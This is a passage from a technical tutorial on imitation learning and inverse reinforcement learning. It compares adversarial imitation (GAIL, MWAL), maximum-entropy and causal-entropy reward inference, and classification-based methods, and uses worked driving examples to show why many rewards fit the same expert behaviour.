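No policy can beat an expert on a feature for which the expert is already optimal, so v was zero in all three cases and neither method was guaranteed to outperform the expert. Both still did, MWAL by a larger margin. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program selects poorly when several policies are better than the expert's.

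In his dissertation, Syed gives a theoretical reason for MWAL's advantage. Under certain technical conditions, the multiplicative-weights method finds a "lexicographically optimal" strategy, which also exploits any weakness in the adversary's play. In the example with the uncertain coast feature, the lexicographically optimal choice would be (6, 8.5) rather than (6, 4).

### From a few features to every possible reward

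*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that the earlier algorithms solve the same game but with different limits on the reward weights an adversary can choose. If the adversary can choose any weights of length at most 1, positive or negative, the apprentice does best by minimising the distance to the expert's feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, the game is Syed and Schapire's.

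A more powerful adversary can assign any reward to each state-action pair, which again forces the apprentice to match the expert's whole occupancy measure. This is true even if rewards can't be negative, because every policy makes the same total number of visits, so none can visit every pair more often than the expert. Allowing every possible reward avoids leaving out something that matters, but the apprentice is then no longer guaranteed to outperform the expert. At the other extreme, Syed and colleagues note that with a single feature, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

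Exact matching isn't practical in a large task, where most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings and the apprentice would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore use a neural-network classifier as the adversary. Their algorithm, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier so that it better distinguishes the apprentice's state-action pairs from the expert's.
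3. Use a reinforcement learning step, limited in size, to make the policy's pairs look more like the expert's to the classifier.

With an ideal classifier, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. GAIL needs neither hand-made features nor a model of the dynamics, but it must interact with the environment during training. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, it needed about as much interaction as training the expert from the true reward.

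GAIL was tested on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Versions of the two feature-based games, which also used neural-network policies, did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged figure. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, moving a simulated arm to a target.

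### Three games with different adversaries

*Of Moments and Matching* extends this view to behaviour cloning and DAgger. In that framework, the adversary picks either a reward function or an action-value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action. The payoff is an average per step. If the apprentice solves the game to within ε, its loss over H steps is at most of the order shown:

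| Adversary picks | States compared | What the apprentice needs | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward | Each agent's own | Recordings and practice | εH | GAIL |
| An action value | The expert's | Recordings only | εH² | Behaviour cloning |
| An action value under the expert's policy | The apprentice's | Practice and an interactive expert | εH × the recoverability constant | DAgger |

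Suppose trips last 100 steps, and on one trip in ten a car swerves into the ditch at the first step and cannot get out. Measured on the expert's states, this is one wrong action per thousand steps. An adversary that picks rewards can also penalise the time spent in the ditch, which is a tenth of all steps. This second measure of the error is a hundred times as large, so an apprentice that makes it small has a much better guarantee.

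Each of the three sets of functions contains the negative of every function in it, so each game has value zero and the best result the apprentice can guarantee is a tie with the expert.

Matching rewards can be a much harder search than comparing actions in a fixed set of states. If each of two actions leads to a new state at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible trajectories. A learner that compares actions only chooses between two actions 100 times.

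Errors in the recorded averages also limit matching. In an example by Swamy and colleagues, the expert's action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If the recordings happen to contain one state more often, the apprentice may take a wrong action to reproduce that imbalance. For tasks with |S| states, H steps and N recordings, the worst-case loss is at most of order H√(|S|/N) for matching and |S|H²/N for cloning. Ignoring constants, matching has the better guarantee up to |S|H² recordings, which is 100,000 for ten states and 100 steps.

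### How well adversarial imitation works now

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyses MB-AIL, which learns a model of the dynamics while it practises. The number of expert recordings it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, whereas for cloning it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Adversarial imitation therefore has the advantage when the possible rewards are few and simple. Cloning has the advantage when the expert is simple and deterministic but the environment is random, because cloning doesn't have to estimate how often the expert reaches each state. (*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) covers faster rates for regularised versions of the game.)

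The paper's experiments used 64 expert trajectories per task and averaged the total reward over three runs:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Every adversarial method, including the earlier OPT-AIL, beat cloning, but none beat the expert. On the humanoid task, GAIL reached only 27% of the expert's reward, whereas Ho and Ermon had reported a perfect match. GAIL's results may therefore depend heavily on the implementation and the amount of practice.

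Non-adversarial alternatives can also be unstable. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compared DAIL, an adversarial method, with cloning and with IQ-Learn, a leading non-adversarial method. DAIL performed best on all four control tasks, and IQ-Learn failed to beat cloning on at least three of them.

Adversarial imitation did less well in a fast game with an opponent. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested GAIL in a simulation of Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to hit a ball into a goal. GAIL's policy had a goals ratio of 1.36 against a cloned policy, but it mostly drifted passively towards the centre of the board. When the researchers varied the distance between peg and ball, the classifier's output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, which gave the policy little to learn from. They don't regard this as a fundamental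 limit of GAIL. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could use up to 1.0, so the classifier may have distinguished them by speed alone.

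## What does a trained classifier reveal about the reward?

The bound for the reduction to classification, εH² · Rmax, holds for every reward between 0 and Rmax at once. An apprentice with a small classification error therefore earns nearly as much as the expert under the true reward, but it would also do so under a reward for driving into the ditch. If r is an allowed reward, so is Rmax − r, which reverses every preference. Applying the bound to both shows that the apprentice can't earn much more than the expert either:

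|J(π_E) − J(π_A)| ≤ ε · H² · Rmax

So successful imitation is not evidence for one reward over another. The same is true of discounted tasks, where a similar bound holds for every reward, as Piot, Geist and Pietquin proved in *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013).

Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. For example, if a driver always keeps straight and is assumed to be optimal, she can't be maximising time in the ditch, because swerving into it would earn more reward. A better classifier estimates the behaviour more accurately, but it can't replace this assumption.

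### An expert who prefers better actions

Assuming that the expert is perfectly optimal is often too strict, since a single mistake contradicts it. A common alternative is to assume a soft-optimal expert, who maximises the expected reward plus β times the entropy of their choices. Entropy measures how random a choice is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂, … it equals Σ pᵢ log(1/pᵢ), which is zero if one option is certain and largest if all are equally likely.

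Let V(s) be the expected total of reward and bonus from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the same total if the expert starts with action a. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the best probabilities for β = 1 by setting a derivative to zero. For general β they are

π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/β)

and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

Economists arrived at the same formula from a different model. Their agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that only the agent can observe. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, both models give every trajectory the same probability. In that case, we can't tell from recorded behaviour, however much we have, whether an expert likes variety or is responding to shocks we can't see.

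Rearranging the formula gives

β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A classifier that outputs probabilities therefore reveals differences between action values. If it gives braking a probability of 90% and accelerating 10%, braking is worth about 2.2β (β log 9) more than accelerating. The recordings don't determine β, so the scale remains unknown. These values also include everything that happens after the action, so they are not the reward for the action alone.

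### The most random way to match the expert

Many distributions over trajectories can match the expert's average features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add a preference that the features don't support.

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic. Let P(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ, f(τ) its feature totals and f_E the average totals in the recordings. We maximise Σ P(τ) log(1/P(τ)) under the conditions that Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f_E and that the probabilities add up to 1. With Lagrange multipliers θ for the first condition and η for the second, setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

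−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = e^(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ · f(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and those with more reward are exponentially more likely. This is how a soft-optimal expert with β = 1 behaves.

The derivation never assumed that the expert maximises anything, yet maximum likelihood under a soft-optimal expert leads to the same weights. The average log-probability of the recorded trajectories is θ · f_E − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

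f_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

which is the observed features minus the predicted ones. The learner raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more often than predicted and lowers the weight of any that it collects less often. It stops when the features match. With deterministic dynamics, the problem has no inferior local solutions in which the search could get stuck.

In the two-road example, the expert averages 6 coast steps and 4 valley steps. With weights of zero, the predicted averages are 5 and 5, so the gradient is (1, −1). The predicted averages match the expert's when a coast step is worth about 0.04 more than a valley step, which gives the coast road a probability of 60%. The projection method gave a difference of 2.

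Suppose there is also a ridge road, which scores 8 on both features. The driver takes it on one trip in a hundred and splits the rest 60/40 as before. The maximum-likelihood weights are about −0.63 for the coast feature and −0.67 for the valley feature. Both are negative because the driver avoids the road with the highest combined score. Syed and Schapire's MWAL algorithm, which assumes that both features are good, would treat this driver as a poor expert and send the apprentice mostly along the ridge. The results differ because the two methods make different assumptions about the expert.

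Listing every trajectory is impossible in a large task, so Ziebart and colleagues use two passes. For each state, the backward pass sums e^reward over all possible continuations, and each action's probability is its share of that sum. The forward pass computes how often the resulting policy visits each state, which gives the predicted features.

They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The features described each road's type, speed and number of lanes, as well as the turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their starting points and destinations.

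| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Each action weighted by its optimal value | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The third model makes an action's probability proportional to e^Q*, where Q* is the value of the action if the driver makes the best choices afterwards. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. This model gives those two routes 25% each and the other route 50%, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third. The actual taxi routes were typically about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy as under this model.

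Predicting routes well does not show that the learned weights are the drivers' real preferences. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out in an extended abstract with the same title that matching the expert's features is enough to earn nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

### When luck affects the outcome

For random dynamics, the 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for tasks in which randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other tasks it can fail badly, because it treats good luck partly as the agent's choice. Suppose a driver can earn 1 for certain or take a 1% chance of earning 10. Under the approximation, the gamble is worth log(0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰), or 5.4, and the driver should choose it about 80 times as often as the certain reward. A soft-optimal driver with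 β = 1 values the gamble at its average, 0.1, and chooses the certain reward about 2.5 times as often as the gamble.

The remedy is maximum *causal* entropy, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. It counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices. The learner solves

min over θ of max over π of [ θ · (μ(π) − μ̂_E) + β · entropy(π) ]

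where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations and μ̂_E is the recorded average. For any given θ, the best π is the soft-optimal policy for the reward θ · φ. The derivative with respect to θ is then the predicted features minus the observed ones, so the minimum again makes them match. Adversarial imitation has the same min-max form.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this min-max method with maximum likelihood, which picks the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. For a soft-optimal policy, the log loss at step t satisfies

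β log(1/π(aₜ | sₜ)) = V(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]

When we add up the steps, most of the values cancel:

β · (log loss) = J*(r) − (recorded reward) + luck

Here J*(r) is the largest attainable total of expected reward and entropy bonus. Luck is the sum, over the start and every later transition, of the value of the state reached minus the value expected beforehand. The other terms on the right, J*(r) minus the recorded reward, equal the loss in the min-max method.

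Luck averages to zero over all the trajectories the expert might produce, so the two methods agree with unlimited data. If the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, luck is zero on every trajectory, and the methods agree on any set of recordings. With random dynamics and finite data, they can disagree.

Suppose a driver can turn right to a bridge or left to a ferry that runs on half of all days. The driver can only find out whether the ferry is running after turning left, and goes back to the bridge if it isn't. The only feature is whether the driver crosses by ferry. In 20 recordings, the driver turns left 10 times, and the ferry is running on 7 of them. Maximum likelihood uses only the turns, so its estimate gives equal value to both turns. The min-max method has to match the 7 ferry crossings in 20 trips, so it predicts a left turn 70% of the time. With β = 1, the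 estimated reward for a ferry crossing is about 1.7.

Maximum likelihood is not always the better choice in practice, because its loss is no longer convex when the dynamics are random. A search may then end in a poor local solution, whereas the min-max loss remains convex. Ziebart and colleagues noted this difficulty in a 2008 footnote. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can both make the best use of the data and run efficiently.

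### A reward made from a cloned policy

Any policy p that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s, a) = β log p(a | s)

At the last step, V(s) = β log Σ p(a | s) = β log 1 = 0, so the value is also zero at every earlier step. Since V is zero everywhere, Q equals r, the soft-optimal policy is p itself, and there is no luck term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that cloning with log loss is equivalent to min-max reward inference over the rewards β log p, for any dynamics and any number of recordings.

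A reward can therefore fit the behaviour perfectly and still only restate the policy. Such a reward exists even for a driver who picks actions at random. An agent trained on it also reproduces the policy only if it has the same entropy bonus. If the clone turns left with probability 0.6, an agent that maximises β log p without the bonus always turns left.

But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that if the expert is soft-optimal, the restated policy log π_E ranks all policies as the true reward does, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. This follows from the equation for the log loss. Luck averages to zero over the trajectories of any policy, so a policy's expected total under β log π_E is its expected total under the true reward minus J*(r), which is the same for every policy.

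A good probabilistic classifier is therefore enough to compare policies in the original task. But it must be accurate in every state those policies reach, including states missing from the recordings. Rare actions are a particular problem, since estimating a probability as 1% instead of 0.1% changes the reward by 2.3β. If the dynamics change, log π_E becomes unreliable as a reward, because it depends on where each action led under the original dynamics.

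### How many recordings the weights need

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound how quickly the min-max method learns when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. After n recordings, the squared error in the weights is of order d*/n, where d* measures the problem's effective size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's exceeds the divergence for the best available reward by order d*/(βn). Earlier bounds for such methods shrank only as 1/√n. If the dynamics are deterministic and some allowed reward explains the expert, d* is βd, and no method can learn the weights faster, apart from logarithmic factors. Otherwise d* can be larger.

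These rates hold only if the weights and features are bounded, there are enough recordings, and every change in the weights changes the behaviour. The two roads fail the last condition because each has 10 steps, so adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change the behaviour.

The condition barely holds when the ridge road is open. A driver who takes that road on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of never taking it in 100 recordings. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as both weights fall, and the estimate stops only at whatever limit the learner has set. The predicted behaviour is still nearly right, because the model gives the ridge road a probability of almost zero instead of 1%. The theorem measures an error in the weights by its effect on behaviour, so such an estimate can count as accurate even though the weights are far off.

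Foster and colleagues obtain the same d/n rate for cloning when the policy's log-probabilities are built from d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who did not run experiments, therefore favour reward inference when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the reverse is true.

### Treating scores as action values

Many classifiers give each action a score rather than a probability and choose the action with the highest score, just as an optimal agent chooses the action with the highest value. A group of French researchers used this resemblance in three methods, all of which assume that the expert is optimal.

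Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced SCIRL (Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012). The reward is again a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s). Let μ_E(s, a) be the expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert. The value of that choice is θ · μ_E(s, a), so the weights of a suitable classifier are also reward weights:

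1. Estimate μ_E(s, a) for every recorded state and every possible action.
2. Train a linear classifier with the score θ · μ_E(s, a), so that the expert's action gets the highest score.
3. Return the reward θ · φ(s).

If the classifier is right in every state, no single departure from the expert's policy pays off, which makes the expert optimal for this reward. For an imperfect classifier with exact feature totals, the expert's value under the inferred reward is below the optimum by at most

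C · 2γε · Rmax/(1 − γ)²

where C measures how much more often another policy could visit a state than the expert does. Errors in the feature totals add a further term. SCIRL needs no planner to find the reward.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this bound trivially. Klein and colleagues respond that a classifier with zero weights would guess at random, so training is very unlikely to return one. Many other rewards remain possible. Take the car beside the ditch, with γ = 0.99 and no fixed end to the trip, and let the features be whether the car is on the road and whether the wheel is straight. Compared with keeping straight, one swerve lowers the road total by 99 and the wheel total by about 1. A classifier with a positive weight on either feature alone would classify every recorded action correctly. One that prefers small weights puts 100 times as much weight on the road as on the wheel.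 This weighting is sensible, but it depends on that preference and on knowing what happens to a car in the ditch, neither of which comes from the expert's actions.

Without a simulator, the learner has no information about what follows a swerve. Klein and colleagues therefore assume that taking any action other than the expert's only delays the expert's action by one step, so the feature totals of the other action are γ times those of the expert's. In the car example, this gives the road and the wheel equal weights, because the assumption leaves out the fact that a car in the ditch stays there.

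SCIRL still worked well with this shortcut on a simulated motorway. With about 100 recorded steps, the optimal policy for its reward drove nearly as well as the expert. An ordinary classifier did worse with 400 steps than SCIRL did with about ten. But the comparison favours SCIRL, because computing the optimal policy required the dynamics, which the classifier did not use, and because the tests started from random states, many of which the expert rarely visited.

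The cascaded method, CSI, does without feature totals. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, first train a classifier and then use regression to turn its scores into a reward. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes the second step as a reversed Bellman equation, which for scores q(s, a) is

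r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[ max q(s′, a′) ]

For each recorded transition, the learner calculates the right-hand side without the expectation, then fits a function of s and a to the results. Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal for the resulting reward. CSI also compared well with other methods on the motorway and on mountain car, a standard control task.

But for any set of classifier scores, this equation defines an r for which those scores are the optimal action values. Optimising r exactly under the same dynamics therefore returns the classifier's policy. If the scores are 1 for keeping straight and 0 for swerving in every state, the reward is 0.01 for keeping straight and −0.99 for swerving, both on the road and in the ditch. Even where the road bends, the reward is higher for going straight. The regression may generalise differently from the classifier in new states,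 but otherwise the reward only restates the policy.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, use the implied reward during training instead. Their method, RCAL, adds a penalty to the classifier's loss, equal to a constant times the average of

| q(s, a) − γ max q(s′, a′) |

over recorded transitions. This favours scores whose implied reward is zero almost everywhere. The transitions can include other people's driving, or random driving, as well as the expert's.

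Suppose random driving has taken the car into the ditch. With the scores from the last example, each swerve adds a penalty of 0.99. Setting every score in the ditch to 0 removes that penalty without affecting accuracy in the expert's states, since the expert is never in the ditch. The implied reward is then 0.01 for each step on the road and 0 in the ditch, which is the true reward scaled down. This result depends on both the information about the dynamics that the penalty adds to the scores and the assumption that rewards are sparse.

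RCAL outputs only a policy. Its loss is not convex, and Piot and colleagues leave the analysis of its theoretical performance to future work. On the motorway task, RCAL beat the same classifier without the penalty, and the margin was wide once they added 100 short random trajectories. With those trajectories, it did about as well as SCIRL, using 30 decision trees instead of 3,645 hand-chosen features. RCAL also did best on 100 randomly generated tasks, but only a tenth of the states in those tasks gave any reward, which suits its assumption that rewards are sparse.

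### When the reward is worth extracting

In a 2013 paper, Piot and colleagues asked whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. Their bound for classification is better than the one for SCIRL, which they took to suggest that estimating a reward only adds errors. But the classification bound limits the apprentice's loss under the true reward, while the SCIRL bound limits a different quantity, the expert's shortfall under the inferred reward.

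The experiments compared a classifier with SCIRL and another reward-inference method on 100 random tasks with 50 to 100 states each. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the classifier did better as the recordings grew longer. When at most 2% of the pairs had any reward, the classifier did somewhat worse and the reward-inference methods improved. When the reward depended only on the state, the reward-inference methods did better than the classifier.

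Piot and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities but kept the same possible next states for each action. With enough data and rewards that were sparse or depended only on the state, policies computed from the inferred rewards outperformed the expert's original policy, and therefore any perfect copy of it. When every state-action pair had a random reward, the original policy remained close to optimal and copying it still worked better. The reward methods had an advantage in these tests because they planned with the new dynamics.

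If the expert is soft-optimal, the learner needs one more piece of information to turn log π_E into a reward it can use under new dynamics, such as the fact that doing nothing always earns zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* combines such a condition with an estimated policy and recovers the reward by ordinary regression. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.66 with 200 trajectories and 0.73 with 2,500. Errors in the estimated policy can grow by a factor of order 1/(1 − γ) in the recovered reward. They are largest when some actions are very rare, so the reward is hard to recover this way from an expert who hardly ever varies, even though such an expert is easy to clone.

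## Which rewards fit the observed behaviour?

Many rewards can explain an expert's policy, even if the learner knows that policy exactly in every state. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the assumed kind of expert would behave as observed. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked a related question in 1964, whether optimal behaviour determines the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

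### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell described the feasible set for a perfectly optimal expert in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their basic result covers a discounted task with finitely many states, a deterministic expert whose whole policy is known, and a reward that depends only on the state.

Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P_E be the table of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, and P_a the same table when the agent takes action a everywhere. The expert's values V satisfy V = R + γP_E V, so

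V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, in any state. Taking action a once in state s and then following the expert earns R(s) + γ(P_a V)(s), while following the expert throughout earns R(s) + γ(P_E V)(s). The term R(s) appears in both because the reward doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels. This leaves

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

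with one inequality for each state. Oh derives it in the same way in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides.

The condition is linear in R, so the sum of any two rewards that fit the behaviour also fits it. Rescaling a fitting reward or adding a constant to it also preserves the fit.

In the example of the car and the ditch, we can ignore the glare and keep two states, road and ditch. Keeping straight leaves the car on the road, swerving puts it in the ditch, and nothing gets it out. The value of each state is its reward divided by 1 − γ. On the road, the condition becomes

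R(road) ≥ R(ditch)

In the ditch, all actions lead to the same place, so the condition is 0 ≥ 0, which always holds. Any reward that is at least as high on the road as in the ditch therefore fits, including 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch, −5 and −1,000, and zero everywhere.

The set grows if the reward may also depend on the action. Suppose that keeping straight on the road earns x per step, swerving off it earns y, and the best action in the ditch earns z per step. Keeping straight forever earns x/(1 − γ). Swerving at once earns y + γz/(1 − γ). The expert's behaviour is optimal if

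x ≥ (1 − γ)y + γz

With γ = 0.9, x = 1 and z = 0, the reward for swerving could be as high as 10 and still fit the observed behaviour. A driver who enjoys a swerve ten times as much as a step of straight driving, but gets no reward afterwards, can keep straight just like a driver who dislikes swerving.

### How Ng and Russell choose one reward

To pick a single reward from this set, Ng and Russell add two preferences. The tutorial *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* (2024) writes the resulting linear program as

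maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_E − P_a)V](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

where the minimum is over actions other than the expert's. The program also requires that the expert be optimal and that no reward exceed Rmax in absolute value. The first sum is a margin. It is large when even the best alternative to the expert's action is much worse. Without the limit Rmax, the learner could increase the margin forever by scaling up the reward. The second sum, with its weight λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

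Suppose there is also a grass verge. A slight swerve takes the car onto the verge and a hard swerve takes it into the ditch, and in both places it stays there for good. The expert always keeps straight. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the program's answer depends on λ:

| Sparsity weight λ | Road | Verge | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Between 5 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

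We couldn't determine which λ to use from any amount of recorded driving. All three answers also give the verge and the ditch the same reward, although the expert's behaviour is equally consistent with a reward of 0.99 for the verge and −1 for the ditch. If a fallen tree later blocks the road, an apprentice that plans with any of these answers will treat driving into the ditch as no worse than driving onto the verge. Ng and Russell call their preferences heuristics. They can be sensible, but they are assumptions about rewards and aren't derived from this expert's behaviour.

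### What a soft-optimal expert adds

A soft-optimal expert's action probabilities give us equations instead of inequalities, because β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In a discounted task, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. Combining the two and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner can estimate π and the dynamics from recordings, but V is the expert's expected future total, and nobody observes it. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v(s) can take its place:

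r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

To check this, we insert the reward into the soft-optimal value equation, V(s) = β log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/β). If we use v as the value of the next state, then Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s). The sum over actions becomes e^(v(s)/β) · Σ π(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is v(s) and v satisfies the equation. Because γ is below 1, no other function does, so v is the true value under this reward and π is the soft-optimal policy.

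With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the expert's policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves n numbers free, one value for each state. More demonstrations make the estimates of the probabilities more accurate, but n numbers still remain free.

Econometricians reached this conclusion first, using their equivalent model with private shocks. Kang credits the classical identification result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Its usual form fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe identification as a foundational challenge that the two fields share.

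### Three rewards for the same driver

Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the driver keeps straight on 90% of steps on the road and swerves into the ditch on the other 10%. In the ditch, where steering has no effect, the driver turns the wheel half the time. The formula gives

- r(road, straight) = log 0.9 + 0.1 · v(road)
- r(road, swerve) = log 0.1 + v(road) − 0.9 · v(ditch)
- r(ditch, either action) = log 0.5 + 0.1 · v(ditch)

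We can set v(road) to zero and vary v(ditch). Reward A sets v(ditch) to zero, reward B sets it to −2.44, and reward C sets it to −5. At −2.44, both actions on the road earn the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping straight on the road | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Swerving on the road | −2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| Each step in the ditch | −0.69 | −0.94 | −1.19 |
| Keeps straight on the original road | 90% | 90% | 90% |
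| Keeps straight if each swerve off the road costs a fine of 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Keeps straight if a barrier returns the car to the road | 90% | 50% | 9% |

Reward A penalises swerving itself. Its −0.69 in the ditch cancels the entropy bonus for steering at random there, so under A the ditch is neither good nor bad. Reward B penalises being in the ditch but not swerving. Reward C gives a positive reward for swerving and penalises being in the ditch more than B does.

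Rewards A, B and C all produce the same behaviour on the original road. Suppose a barrier is then added that returns a swerving car to the road. Under A, the driver still goes straight 90% of the time because the penalty for swerving remains. Under B, the driver no longer has any reason to avoid swerving and chooses at random. Under C, the driver swerves most of the time. By choosing v(ditch), we can make the predicted share of straight driving any percentage strictly between 0 and 100 without changing the fit to the recordings.

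Reward A is β log π, the reward that only restates the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic, because the driver can choose well without looking ahead.

### Potential shaping

The terms with v in them have a familiar form. Take any function Φ(s), called a potential, and pay the agent an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. The discounted payments over a trip are

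[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the sum of the shaping rewards along a trajectory, each positive term cancels the negative term after it, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so these rewards give it no reason to change its behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

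With Φ = −v, the expected shaping term is v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert is therefore β log π plus a shaping term. The feasible set for a perfectly optimal expert is larger. For example, it includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which shaping cannot produce from a reward of 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch.

A and B give different forecasts once the barrier is up, even though shaping is harmless in every environment, because shaping rewards depend on where the car ends up, while the table gives one number per state and action. The reward for swerving is 2.20 higher under B than under A because swerving used to lead to the ditch. If the learner had recorded this extra reward for going from road to ditch, a swerve that ended on the road would no longer receive it, and the forecast would stay at 90%. Because the table attaches it to swerving instead, the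 extra reward remains after the barrier goes up.

Keeping better track of which rewards fit the observed behaviour does not show which reward predicts new behaviour correctly. A driver who cares only about avoiding the ditch, for example, has no reason to steer carefully beside a barrier.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to choose a reward is to assume that it depends on where the car is and not on the steering. Both actions on the road must then earn the same reward, which requires v(road) − v(ditch) = 2.44. This gives reward B, up to a constant added to every state.

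Cao and colleagues worked out when this assumption is enough. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The road and the ditch are linked because the driver on the road can choose either. With deterministic dynamics, the soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. With random dynamics, the same result holds if each state offers enough sufficiently different actions. The actions matter because an agent with only one action reveals nothing about its reward, even if all the states are linked. Justin Fu and colleagues gave an earlier version of the theorem in 2018, but did not state precisely what the actions had to be able to do.

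Recordings can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If the driver also kept the wheel straight 90% of the time in the ditch, no state-only reward would fit, because both actions there lead to the same place and such a reward would make them equally likely. But the assumption can pass this test and still be false, since reward A, which depends on the steering, fits the driver in the table as well as B.

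### Tasks that end at a known time

A deadline can distinguish A from B even if the reward is allowed to depend on the action. A driver with reward B avoids the ditch only because of the steps still to come, so the driver keeps straight 50% of the time at the last step, 68% with two steps left and 76% with three. Under reward A, the driver keeps straight 90% of the time at every step.

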